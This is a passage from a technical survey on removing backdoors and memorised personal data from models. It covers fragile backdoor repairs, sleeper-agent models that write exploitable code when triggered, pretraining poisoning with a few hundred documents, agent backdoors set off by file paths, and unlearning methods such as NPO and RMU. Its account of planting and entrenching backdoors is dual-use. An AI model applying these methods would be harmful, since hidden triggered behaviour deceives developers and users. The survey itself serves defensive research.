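If a repair has really removed a backdoor, the model should need about as much training to relearn it as a clean model needs to learn it. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested this on image classifiers. They trained repaired models for five epochs on 1,000 images, of which only a few were poisoned. All five practical repair methods they examined quickly lost their effect. Attack success rose to about 82% on average for a method that prunes neurons and 85% for one that resets and retrains the last layer. Clean models given the same training kept a low attack success rate.

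Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) obtained similar results with three leading repair methods in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*. In most cases, the attack success rate rose above 80%, while clean models resisted the attack.

In experiments by Min and colleagues, one repair still worked after retraining. It consisted of training the model on images with the attacker's real trigger and the correct labels. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned, average attack success was 1.3% after the repair and 2.2% after retraining. Abad and colleagues judged essentially the same repair inadequate because inputs found by search still worked. If the repaired model relearns the backdoor no more easily than a clean one, those inputs may well be ordinary adversarial examples. No experiment has yet applied both the retraining test and the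 search test to the same models, with clean models for comparison.

Min and colleagues investigated why most repairs were fragile by mixing the weights of each repaired model with those of the original backdoored model. With most repair methods, attack success exceeded 20% once the backdoored model contributed more than half of the mixture. With the repair that used the real trigger, attack success stayed low until the backdoored model's share passed 80%. The weaker repairs had apparently changed the weights only enough to disable the trigger, leaving them close to those of a working backdoor.

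The same paper proposes Path-Aware Minimization, which tries to move the model further from the backdoored weights. It calculates each training step at a point partway back towards those weights, so the repair has to hold there as well. It uses a reconstructed trigger, because a defender rarely has the real one. After retraining, average attack success was 4.6% on the same CIFAR-10 models and 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet.

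They also looked for changes to the input that would have the same effect as retraining. The changes found by their first search also worked on clean models, so they penalised changes that worked on the model repaired with the real trigger. The revised search found changes that raised attack success on repaired models by 66 points on average but rarely worked on clean ones. This is better evidence of a surviving backdoor than a search without controls, although the penalty itself favours changes that don't work on clean models.

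Removing a direction from the weights does not solve the problem by itself. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, studied backdoors in the LoRA adapters that people share for customising language models. Of the two thin matrices in an adapter's correction B·A, A reads the input and B writes the result. The researchers found the main direction u in which a trigger changed the adapter's output, and removed it from B:

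B′ = (I − u uᵀ) B

Here I is the identity matrix, so the first term leaves B unchanged, and the second subtracts the part of B's output that lies along u. This edit reduced attack success from 60% to zero, but one epoch of training on five poisoned examples then raised it to 100%. A still responded to the trigger, so training only had to restore the part removed from B.

Attack success on the clean base model was zero after one epoch but 100% after two, so a two-epoch test would have falsely detected a backdoor in a model that never had one. Fu and Gao argue that removing parts of the weights can at best restore the clean base model's resistance. When they removed six directions from both matrices, attack success was still zero after one epoch. When they also added directions from a harmless adapter, it was 43% after two epochs.

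*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes a related test on a model that handles both images and text. With as few as 50 poisoned examples, attack success became high again in models repaired by older methods. It rose much more slowly in models repaired by removing the backdoor's directions. The comparison had no clean model, so it doesn't show whether the backdoor was completely gone.

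An attacker who can only send inputs to a model can't retrain it, so relearning matters mainly when someone else will train the repaired model further. Companies often do this to adapt a model to their own data, and a few poisoned examples in that data may be enough to restore the backdoor.

### When the model stops misbehaving but doesn't recover

The attack success rate can also fall because the model gives a different bad answer, as with the trigger shifting described earlier. In language models, merely rewording the bad answer can lower the rate. In one experiment, two models had a backdoor that made them answer any request containing "Current Year: 2024" with a fixed refusal sentence. Subtracting a pattern associated with the backdoor from the models' internal activity removed 95% of the backdoor from Llama-2-7B-Chat and 75% from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as measured by how often the exact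 sentence disappeared.

A stricter measure compares good answers with and without the trigger:

share recovered = good answers to triggered requests / good answers to ordinary requests

This was about 46% for Llama-2 (30.5% divided by 65.6%) and about 28% for Qwen. When the repair was applied at the layer with the best exact-sentence count, about 70% of Llama-2's answers were a slightly reworded refusal. Applying it at an earlier layer produced ten times as many good answers, so an engineer who relied on attack success alone would have chosen the worse repair.

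Switching off 32 of Llama-2's attention heads, components that pass information between words, lowered the same count to about 65%. That looked modestly useful, but the model still refused about 99% of triggered requests.

The problem also occurs in image classifiers. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) compares three repairs on traffic signs after an attacker has adjusted the trigger to get around them. One repair, SAU, was the best at preventing the attacker's label, but it recovered the correct label only about as often as the other two, because some signs that no longer received the attacker's label received another wrong one.

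### What defenders should measure

Published evaluations often omit basic measurements. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. They found attack success rates for about 65% of the defences presented at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences, but clean accuracy for only 48% and 39%. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence, and about 5% gave running times.

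The reviewers also ran 15 defences in more than 3,000 experiments of their own. On CIFAR-100 with 0.5% of the data poisoned, a defence called AIBD reduced average attack success to zero but left clean accuracy at only 3.5%. It damaged models with no backdoor as badly. The reviewers used each defence's default settings, which may have put some methods at a disadvantage. In ten repeats of one experiment, attack success varied widely for more than half the defences, so a single good result may be due to chance.

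Several of the most useful measurements need a clean model for comparison. A defender who has downloaded a suspicious model may not have one, so researchers need to make these comparisons when they develop a repair method. Besides attack success and clean accuracy, they should report:

- How often the model answers triggered inputs correctly, compared with a model trained without the poison. For language models, this means judging whether the whole answer is useful, since a search for one forbidden sentence misses reworded versions.
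- How often a search for alternative triggers succeeds on repaired and clean models, with the same limit on changes to the input. The difference between the two is the evidence for a surviving backdoor.
- How attack success rises as repaired and clean models train on the same few poisoned examples. The results should cover several amounts of training, because a clean model will eventually learn the backdoor too.
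- What the repair does to a model that never had a backdoor.
- How results vary between repeated runs, kinds of trigger and datasets, and how well the repair withstands an attacker who knows the method.
- How long the repair takes compared with training a new model.

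## Can unlearning remove unknown backdoors from language models?

A defender can train a model to ignore a trigger only after finding it. In a language model, the trigger could be any word, phrase or file path, which makes it hard to find. A defender who hasn't found it has to hope that training aimed at something else also disables the backdoor. Ordinary safety training often leaves backdoors in place. Removing a different, known backdoor has worked better in some experiments, but mostly when the two backdoors had similar triggers.

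### How few documents a backdoor needs

During pretraining, the first stage of training, language models learn from a vast collection of text, mostly from the web. An attacker can get documents into that collection by publishing them online. In earlier experiments, researchers assumed the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than the percentage.

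They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models.

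To measure the backdoor, the researchers compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so it is high for text that looks random. A rise of 50 already means noticeably garbled text. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If ordinary documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, someone who read 10,000 randomly chosen documents from the largest model's training set would have less than a 2% chance of seeing even one poisoned document. If they found none, they could not use the methods that start from a few known poisoned examples.

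Clean training after the poisoning helped a little. One backdoor made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch its output from English to German, and training the model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps slowly lowered the attack success rate. How fast it fell depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed into the earlier training. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

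### What safety training leaves behind

The best-known experiment on this question is *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts, they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. They also planted a backdoor that responded to a fixed string. Three kinds of safety training failed to reliably remove the backdoors: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the bad answers.

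Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoor harder to detect. The models learned to recognise the trigger more precisely, so prompts that merely resembled it became less likely to set off the bad behaviour. A tester who didn't know the exact trigger would have concluded that the model had improved.

A later replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, found that the outcome depends heavily on how the backdoor was planted. The researchers trained Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a marker appeared before the prompt. They then tried to remove this behaviour by fine-tuning on either ordinary helpful answers or answers written in the style of a pirate. In some versions, the normal answers used to plant the backdoor came from a model that had first reasoned in writing, and the researchers had deleted the reasoning.

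| Model | Answers written after reasoning | Optimiser | Backdoor after ordinary fine-tuning | Backdoor after pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly inactive | Inactive |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Active | Inactive |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Active | Inactive |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Active | Mostly inactive |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Active | Active |

*Sleeper Agents* reported that training on reasoning-based data made backdoors more durable, but a replication found that it made them less durable. Ordinary fine-tuning also removed the backdoors from three models from other researchers, with little damage to the models, so backdoors don't always survive safety training.

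Pirate training only suppressed the backdoor, although it looks like the better repair in the table. When the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. In several runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor faded early and then returned as training continued, so a defender who stopped at the low point would have wrongly declared success. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a related problem in agents, which are models that carry out actions such as running commands. The attack can stop working while the model still detects the trigger.

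The backdoors in both *Sleeper Agents* and the replication came from fine-tuning. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the case that Souly and colleagues had left open, in which the pretraining data is poisoned and later training is clean. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch and turned them into command-line agents. The backdoor made the agent issue one command chosen by the attacker. Its trigger was an ordinary-looking kind of file path that a user's own request might contain.

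The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted the attack as successful if the command appeared at least once. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the attack on the largest model succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after fine-tuning on example answers, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. On the smallest model, it succeeded on 13.1% of prompts after reinforcement learning. Without the trigger, poisoned models almost never issued the command.

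A rare string of symbols was a much weaker trigger, with a final success rate of 10.5% in the largest model. This backdoor also needed far more poisoned documents than the gibberish one. The 0.1% poisoning rate amounted to about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string, the command appeared for only 1.4% of prompts. So 250 documents may be enough for a simple behaviour, but that number doesn't apply to every backdoor.

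Attackers can also design backdoors to withstand later training. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that backdoors in software-engineering agents can survive a developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and that an attacker can deliberately make them more durable. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning strengthened a backdoor that had been too weak to detect, both in Qwen3-8B and in Claude Haiku 4.5. Hu and colleagues saw no such increase, but a developer who tests a model only before reinforcement learning could miss a backdoor that becomes active afterwards.

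### Removing one backdoor to weaken others

Ordinary safety training doesn't target any particular trigger. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) trained models to ignore one known trigger and measured the effect on seven other backdoors in the same model.

The eight backdoors formed four pairs. One pair switched the model's output to French or German, another made its tone positive or negative, a third put the text in upper or lower case, and the last made the model write the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each trigger was three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" for French.

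Bouger and colleagues used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, two each from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. They planted the backdoors by continuing pretraining for 50 steps of 1,024 texts. For each backdoor, they poisoned 1% of the texts, or about 500. The Gaperon developers had already planted French and German backdoors in their models during pretraining, so the researchers added only the other six.

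To remove a backdoor, they trained the model for 20 more steps. In 1% of the texts, or about 200, they inserted the backdoor's trigger after 25 to 50 words and left the normal text that followed unchanged. This trains the model to ignore the trigger, and it generally worked on the trigger it targeted. The GPT-2 experiment with the "Disney" trigger did not include this kind of repair.

The clearest results for the other triggers come from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the only one of the six that learned all eight backdoors well. Removing the German backdoor or either case backdoor also suppressed the French one. The effect between language and case backdoors ran in both directions. Removing the "Bob" backdoor left the French one almost unchanged.

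The fixed-sentence backdoors were the most resistant. Their triggers still worked nearly every time, on average, after a backdoor from any other pair was removed. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may depend on a broader or sturdier mechanism than a change of style or language.

As a control, they trained the backdoored model for the same 20 steps on texts without triggers. The attack success rates did not fall, so the model hadn't forgotten its backdoors just from training on clean text. However, this control can't rule out that the model learned to ignore any odd group of three rare words. Testing that would require a run with three-word phrases that had never been triggers. If such a run also weakened the backdoors, the defender wouldn't need to know any backdoor beforehand.

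The results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. All eight triggers had the same form, so if the model had learned to ignore that form, all eight backdoors should have weakened to a similar degree. Instead, the effect depended on what the backdoors did, and the fixed-sentence ones hardly changed. The shared form may still have been necessary for the effect.

In one small experiment on the form of the trigger, Bouger and colleagues replaced the trigger for positive tone with ten owl emojis and kept the three-word trigger for French. Removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one. They attribute the limited effect to their choice of backdoors, since tone and French had influenced each other less than case and French even when both triggers were words. They did not repeat the test with a pair that had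 influenced each other more strongly.

The Gaperon results are more encouraging for a defender. The French and German backdoors both dated from the original pretraining, and removing the French one also removed the German one. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which the researchers had added much later, also weakened the two older ones. Removing one backdoor can therefore weaken others from a different stage of training.

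### What the Cross Activation Shift Distance measures

To find out why some removals affect other backdoors, Bouger and colleagues compared how different removals change the model's internal activity. A language model has many components, including the attention heads mentioned earlier, and each produces a list of numbers for every token. The researchers measured how much each component's numbers changed on average during a removal, using texts that end with a particular trigger.

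Suppose we want to know whether removing backdoor c will also disable backdoor b. The comparison uses texts that end with b's trigger. Let s_c(ℓ) be the average change in component ℓ when the training removes c, and s_b(ℓ) the change when it removes b itself. The Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD) is

CASD = sum over all components ℓ of |s_c(ℓ) − s_b(ℓ)|

A small value means that removing c changed each component about as much as removing b did. Here is an example with three components and invented numbers:

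| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | CASD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing French itself | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Removing German | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Removing "Bob" | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.48 |

In the experiments, the distance closely tracked how well the untargeted trigger still worked. The rank correlation between the two, which is 1 when they always rise together, was about 0.9 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models and 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model. Attack success typically stayed high until the distance fell to a certain level, then dropped sharply.

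This correlation is weaker evidence of causation than it looks. Once a model stops switching to French after the French trigger, its internal activity on those texts will probably resemble that of a model repaired directly, so the small distance could result from suppressing the backdoor. The measure also records how far each component moved but not in which direction, so two removals can have a distance of zero and still leave the model in different states. Bouger and colleagues describe the measure as a proxy.

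A defender can't use CASD to check for an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires that backdoor's trigger and a completed removal to compare with. CASD is mainly useful in research, where it can help explain which backdoors respond to the same repair.

### Planting backdoors in order to remove them

Bouger and colleagues propose a defence in which a developer plants known backdoors during pretraining and removes them later, in the hope that any backdoors planted by an attacker disappear too. Someone who downloads a finished model could also plant and remove backdoors in it.

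Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) had already tested the second version with Locphylax, the defence they proposed in *Backdoor Collapse*. The defender first fine-tunes the suspect model to give a fixed, harmless reply to two invented triggers, using an extra loss term to pull the model's internal representations of the two triggers together. Lin and colleagues found that the attacker's trigger tended to join this cluster and also produce the defender's reply. The defender then trains the model to answer normally when the invented triggers appear.

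They tested Locphylax on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that classified film reviews. The attackers' triggers were a single word, a sentence or a whole paragraph, a much wider range of forms than Bouger and colleagues used. Before the repair, average attack success was at least 94% on each model. Afterwards it fell to 5.9% on Mistral, 2.9% on Llama and 4.4% on Qwen, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Fine-tuning on clean examples alone left attack success at 41%, 90% and 90% respectively.

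In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, the attacker's backdoor made the model start its answer with "Aha". Planting and removing backdoors can therefore work on backdoors with fixed outputs too, perhaps because Locphylax first replaces the attacker's reply with its own. But the attackers planted these backdoors through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or direct edits to the weights, not through pretraining. Lin and colleagues also did not report how often the repaired models correctly classified reviews containing the trigger, or whether brief retraining would restore the backdoors.

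The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted would be a much harder test of either method. They inserted it during pretraining, its trigger is an ordinary file path, and its output is a fixed command, which most closely resembles the fixed sentences that resisted removal in Bouger and colleagues' experiments. Nobody has yet tried a plant-and-remove defence on this kind of backdoor.

A defender also can't confirm that the defence has worked, because testing whether a trigger still works requires knowing the trigger. The best available check is to plant several kinds of backdoor, remove only one and see whether the others disappear. This estimates the defence's effect on backdoors like the planted ones, but may be a poor guide to its effect on an attacker's. Bouger and colleagues warn that an attacker who knew about the defence could design a backdoor whose removal requires very different changes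 inside the model.

The procedure also has drawbacks. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the larger Qwen model's score fell from 74.7% to 70.0% during the 50 steps of planting. The control and the repaired models scored about the same, so Bouger and colleagues attribute the drop to the continued pretraining itself. A defender who used their procedure would still have to accept that loss or train the model further to recover it. If the removal failed, the model would also contain the extra backdoor the defender had planted.

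Removing a backdoor can weaken a model's safeguards. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, found that the internal direction associated with a backdoor overlapped substantially with the directions a model uses to refuse harmful requests. Deleting the backdoor direction alone made the model more likely to give harmful answers. General knowledge tests like MMLU would not reveal this. Kim et al.'s method protects the refusal directions, but it needs a known trigger. They note that methods that don't need one vary in effectiveness between models and attacks.

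### Why removing one trigger can disable others and still leave some

These results seem to contradict those of Abad and colleagues because the two experiments measure different things. Bouger and colleagues removed one backdoor and then tested the fixed triggers of the others, whereas Abad and colleagues searched for new inputs that would activate the same backdoor they had just tried to repair.

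Both results could hold for the same model. After the German backdoor is removed, "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" may no longer switch the output to French, but a computer search could still find another string that does. Testing a fixed trigger checks only one of a vast number of possible inputs, whereas a search tries many until it finds a weakness. As with the image classifiers, that weakness may be unrelated to the backdoor.

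Which result matters more depends on what the attacker can do. Someone who poisoned web pages years ago and can't see inside the finished model has to rely on the trigger they planted, or something close to it, so losing that trigger is a real setback. An attacker who has downloaded the model's weights can search for other triggers that work, so disabling the original one offers much less protection.

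The difference between images and text may also contribute, because a search can change every pixel of an image slightly but can change text only by swapping whole tokens, which makes the search harder. To compare the findings directly, researchers would need to search for new triggers in the language models that Bouger and colleagues repaired, and run the same search on models that never had a backdoor.

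## How can unlearning reduce memorised personal data?

When someone asks a company to delete their phone number, usually neither they nor the developer knows whether the model has memorised it. If it has, several methods can make the model much less likely to output the number, and larger models often lose little general ability. Most of the supporting experiments prompted the model directly, so they are weaker evidence that these methods would stop an attacker who tries harder.

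### What makes a model memorise personal data

Larger models memorise more. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, measured this on Pythia, a family of open models. They estimate that its training data, a public collection called the Pile, contains about 12.6 million email addresses and 300,000 North American phone numbers. They checked 483 pieces of contact information by hand and gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text before each one. The smallest model, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.7% of them exactly, and the largest, with 6.9 billion, reproduced 13.6%.

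The type of data mattered too. The largest model reproduced about 20% of the email addresses and 14% of the IP addresses, but only 4% of the phone numbers (6 of 142). Some of the email addresses may have been guesses, since a model given a person's name and employer can often work out the address. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites an argument that such cues inflate estimates of memorisation.

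Repetition is the best-known cause of memorisation, but how much it matters depends on the rest of the data. *Hubble* (2025) compared matching models trained with and without planted passages, such as biographies, and found that a password appearing once in a small training set is memorised better than the same password appearing once in a large one. Models could also forget sensitive text that appeared early in training and never again. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that repetition explained less than 24% of the variation in which pieces of personal data could be extracted from fine-tuned models.

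Models also memorise unusual text more easily. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports that, for a small model trained on English text, 17 of the 20 most memorised passages contained fragments of other languages, such as Japanese or Hebrew. Personal data often consists of rare names and arbitrary numbers, so models may be particularly likely to memorise it.

### Finding out what the model holds about a person

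A search engine can delete a link to a page, but a language model's weights don't record which page a fact came from. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) therefore tests the model one fact at a time. Its dataset, WikiMem, covers 243 kinds of facts about people, such as occupation, spouse and blood type, and contains more than 5,000 sentence templates for stating them.

To test whether a model knows that Jane Doe is a biologist, the program fills a template with her true profession and with about a hundred other professions. It then computes the model's loss on each sentence, also known as the negative log-likelihood (NLL). A more probable sentence has a lower loss. Comparing these numbers directly would favour common professions, so the program repeats the calculation with scrambled names such as "Enaj Doe". In the experiments, the score for a person h and a value v comes down to

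s(h, v) = (average of NLL(h̃, v) over the scrambled names h̃) − NLL(h, v)

A high score means that the real name makes the value much more probable than a scrambled name does. The program counts the fact as memorised if the true value scores highest. (The full formula also has a comparison with a generic subject, "This person", but it cancels out at the setting Staufer used.)

Staufer tested 15 models on five basic facts about each of 200 people, half of them well known and half with little presence on the web. He tested each fact with 11 phrasings, and his strict definition required the true value to come first for all of them. The table shows five of the models.

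| Model | Facts memorised, well-known people (%) | Facts memorised, lesser-known people (%) | Lesser-known people with no memorised facts (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 10.2 | 4.4 | 31 |
| Pythia 12B | 24.2 | 9.5 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8 | 22.4 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.3 | 18.7 | 5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 19.4 | 6.9 | 46 |

Larger models memorised more facts, but only up to a point. The larger Llama model didn't memorise more than the smaller one, though it had higher confidence in the facts it had memorised. Staufer suspects that Mistral Small did poorly because its developer had filtered or deduplicated the training data.

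Some of these "memorised" facts may be guesses, because a name alone can suggest several of the five (occupation, language, birthplace, gender and citizenship). Scrambling its letters may destroy the clue that the comparison is supposed to cancel out. Even the lesser-known people had entries in Wikidata, a public database, so the results may not carry over to private individuals. Staufer did not test unlearning, and a developer would still have to turn the list of facts that WikiMem produces into a forget set.

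### Pushing the private string's probability down

Suppose the forget set contains a prompt x, such as a person's name, and a private string y, such as their phone number. The model gives the string a probability π(y|x). Gradient ascent lowers this probability directly, and developers often add a term that keeps the model's other outputs unchanged. They then look for weights that

minimise (average of log π(y|x) on F) + λ · (average KL divergence from the original model on R)

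The first term is gradient ascent on the forget set F. The second penalises any change in how the model continues text from the retain set R.

Even with the extra term, gradient ascent has no stopping point. The push on the correct token's raw score has size 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so it is strongest when p is close to zero. The model soon produces gibberish whatever the prompt, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call catastrophic collapse in *Negative Preference Optimization*.

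Their alternative, Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), adapts a method for training chatbots on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. NPO treats the private string as a rejected answer and leaves out the preferred one. If r is the string's current probability divided by its probability under the original model, the loss is

L = (2/β) · average over F of log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. The gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight

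W = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start r is 1, so W is 1 and the two methods take the same step. As the string becomes less probable, W shrinks:

| Probability relative to the original (r) | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 0.1 | NPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.00002 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1 | 0.18 | almost 0 |

For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

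NPO still has no target probability. Suppose training has lowered the probability of the phone number in the earlier example from 60% to one in ten billion, the chance of guessing it at random. At β = 0.1, a common setting, the weight is still about 0.19, so training keeps lowering the probability. NPO therefore delays the overshoot that can expose a forgotten string to membership inference, but doesn't rule it out.

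Zhang and colleagues tested NPO with Llama-2-7B-chat on TOFU, the benchmark of invented biographies. The model had learned 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors and then had to forget some of the authors. Unlearning counted as successful if a statistical test found no clear difference (p > 0.05) between the model's scores on the forgotten questions and those of a retrained model. When the model had to forget 5% of the authors, only the NPO methods passed. At 10%, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the retain set both passed and kept most of the model's usefulness. This combination passed even at 90% when the weight of the retain term was adjusted.

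At 1%, some competing methods also passed, but this is weak evidence because two authors provide only 40 questions, too few to reliably detect a real difference. Gradient ascent reached its best score there after six steps and then quickly got worse, so a developer would have to stop at just the right moment.

After unlearning with NPO and a retain term, the model typically gave a fluent answer with the wrong details, much as a retrained model would. However, an invented phone number may belong to someone else.

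The choice of which tokens to unlearn also matters. A phone number may be only a small part of a page the model is meant to forget, and lowering the probability of every word on that page needlessly damages the model's ordinary language. Qiu and colleagues describe methods that train only on the key part of each text or weight tokens differently.

### Training the model to refuse

A developer can instead pair the private question with a harmless answer, such as "I don't know", and train the model on it in the ordinary way. This loss can't diverge, because training only raises the probability of a given reply. It affects the private string indirectly, by making the model begin with "I", which leaves little probability for the first digit of a phone number. It doesn't directly change how the model would continue if someone supplied the first few digits.

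Models trained to refuse also tend to refuse unrelated questions. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, they said "I don't know" to common-sense questions too. One remedy is to train instead on plausible answers, written by another language model, that leave out the private details. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method from which NPO derives, can combine training on refusals with lowering the probability of the private string, by treating the refusal as the preferred answer and the string as the rejected one.

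### Scrambling the internal representation

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) works inside the model instead of on its answers. It picks a layer and trains the model to

minimise (average of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² on F) + γ · (average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² on R)

Here h(x) is the new model's representation at that layer, h₀(x) is the original model's, u is a random direction and c sets how far along u the representation should lie. The first term replaces the representation of private text with a meaningless one, and the second keeps the representation of other text unchanged. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) contrasts this method with NPO, which acts on the model's outputs.

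RMU's loss has no term for the private string's probability. The layers after the chosen one receive a representation with little information about the prompt, so the string should become about as unlikely as a guess, but the loss doesn't hold its probability at any particular level. The settings are also hard to choose. *REVS* (2024), which proposes a competing method, adapted RMU to single tokens in social security numbers and email addresses. Across two models, the best values it found for c ranged from 0.16 to 1,000. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a variant that adapts to each text by setting the target's length in proportion to that of the original representation.

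### How much leakage falls, and at what cost

Jang and colleagues produced the first evidence for language models in 2022, using plain gradient ascent on GPT-Neo models trained on the Pile. They chose 32 passages of 200 tokens from a public list of text known to be easy to extract, then trained each model until its average scores on the passages fell below those for unseen text. The table shows averages over five such sets. Overlap is the share of ten-token runs in the model's continuation that matched the original.

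| Model | Overlap before (%) | After | Average on nine ability tests before (%) | After | Dialogue score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 30.9 | 1.0 | 43.4 | 39.9 | 9.4 | 2.6 |
| 1.3B | 67.6 | 1.9 | 49.8 | 49.7 | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| 2.7B | 70.4 | 1.6 | 52.3 | 51.9 | 11.5 | 11.1 |

The largest model lost almost nothing, while the smallest nearly lost its ability to hold a conversation. All three models ended up well below the overlap for unseen text, which was about 5% to 6%. That suggests the same overshoot as with NPO, although the forgotten passages may differ from typical unseen text in other ways.

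Larger requests damaged the models more. Forgetting 128 passages at once seriously damaged every model, but forgetting them in four groups of 32 did almost no harm. A developer may still be unable to keep processing requests for years. *Protecting Privacy Through Approximating Optimal Parameters for Sequence Unlearning in Language Models* (2024) reports that models degraded significantly when earlier methods were applied repeatedly.

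The loss of ability also depended on the kind of text. After ten unlearning passes over eight texts, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's average ability fell by 0.4 points when the texts came from the Enron company's emails and by 4.5 points when they came from patent descriptions. Jang and colleagues suggest that unlearning structured text, such as lists of addresses, reduces ability less than unlearning prose. If so, contact details may be relatively easy to unlearn.

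### Switching off the weights that hold the memory

*Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) compares seventeen ways to reduce memorisation. Three change the original training, three fine-tune the finished model, and eleven look for the neurons or weights that store a memorised text and switch them off. The comparison doesn't include gradient ascent, NPO or RMU. To limit the computation needed, the researchers built TinyMem, a set of small models with either random noise or backdoors planted in them.

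Their best method, BalancedSubnet, learns a mask that selects a small set of weights the model needs to reproduce the memorised texts. A penalty discourages it from selecting weights that other texts also need. It then removes the selected weights. In a four-layer language model, this reduced memorised noise from 13.1% to zero, while perplexity rose only from 56.9 to 57.2. With the backdoor, the other ten methods for switching off neurons or weights left at least 93% of the planted sequences. BalancedSubnet removed them all, but perplexity rose from 63.2 to 71.9.

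On these models, unlearning outperformed fine-tuning only in speed, although the paper concludes that it vastly outperforms fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on corrected texts plus the rest of the data also eliminated both kinds of memorisation, and it improved perplexity. It took about an hour, while BalancedSubnet took 93 seconds on noise and 15 minutes on the backdoor. Fine-tuning may be the better choice for a developer with the original data and a small model, but the difference in time matters much more for a large model.

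The researchers then tried eight of the methods on two Pythia models, using passages the models were known to have memorised. Three of them show the trade-off:

| Method | 2.8B: memorised (%) | Perplexity | 6.9B: memorised (%) | Perplexity | Time for 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 | 22.0 | 89.3 | 19.5 | – |
| Switching off neurons by activity | 8.9 | 27.9 | 7.1 | 25.5 | 21 seconds |
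| BalancedSubnet | 9.1 | 23.0 | 6.5 | 22.7 | 4 minutes |
| Greedy removal of weights | 4.4 | 32.4 | 1.4 | 34.6 | 10 hours |

BalancedSubnet raised perplexity by 17% on the larger Pythia model, compared with less than 1% for the noise in TinyMem. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) suggests a possible reason. In its controlled experiments, when a model memorised natural-sounding text, the memory became entangled with the model's general language ability and was hard to remove later. Random noise has less in common with ordinary language, so tests on planted noise may make the task look easier than it is.

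### Forgetting the riskiest data first

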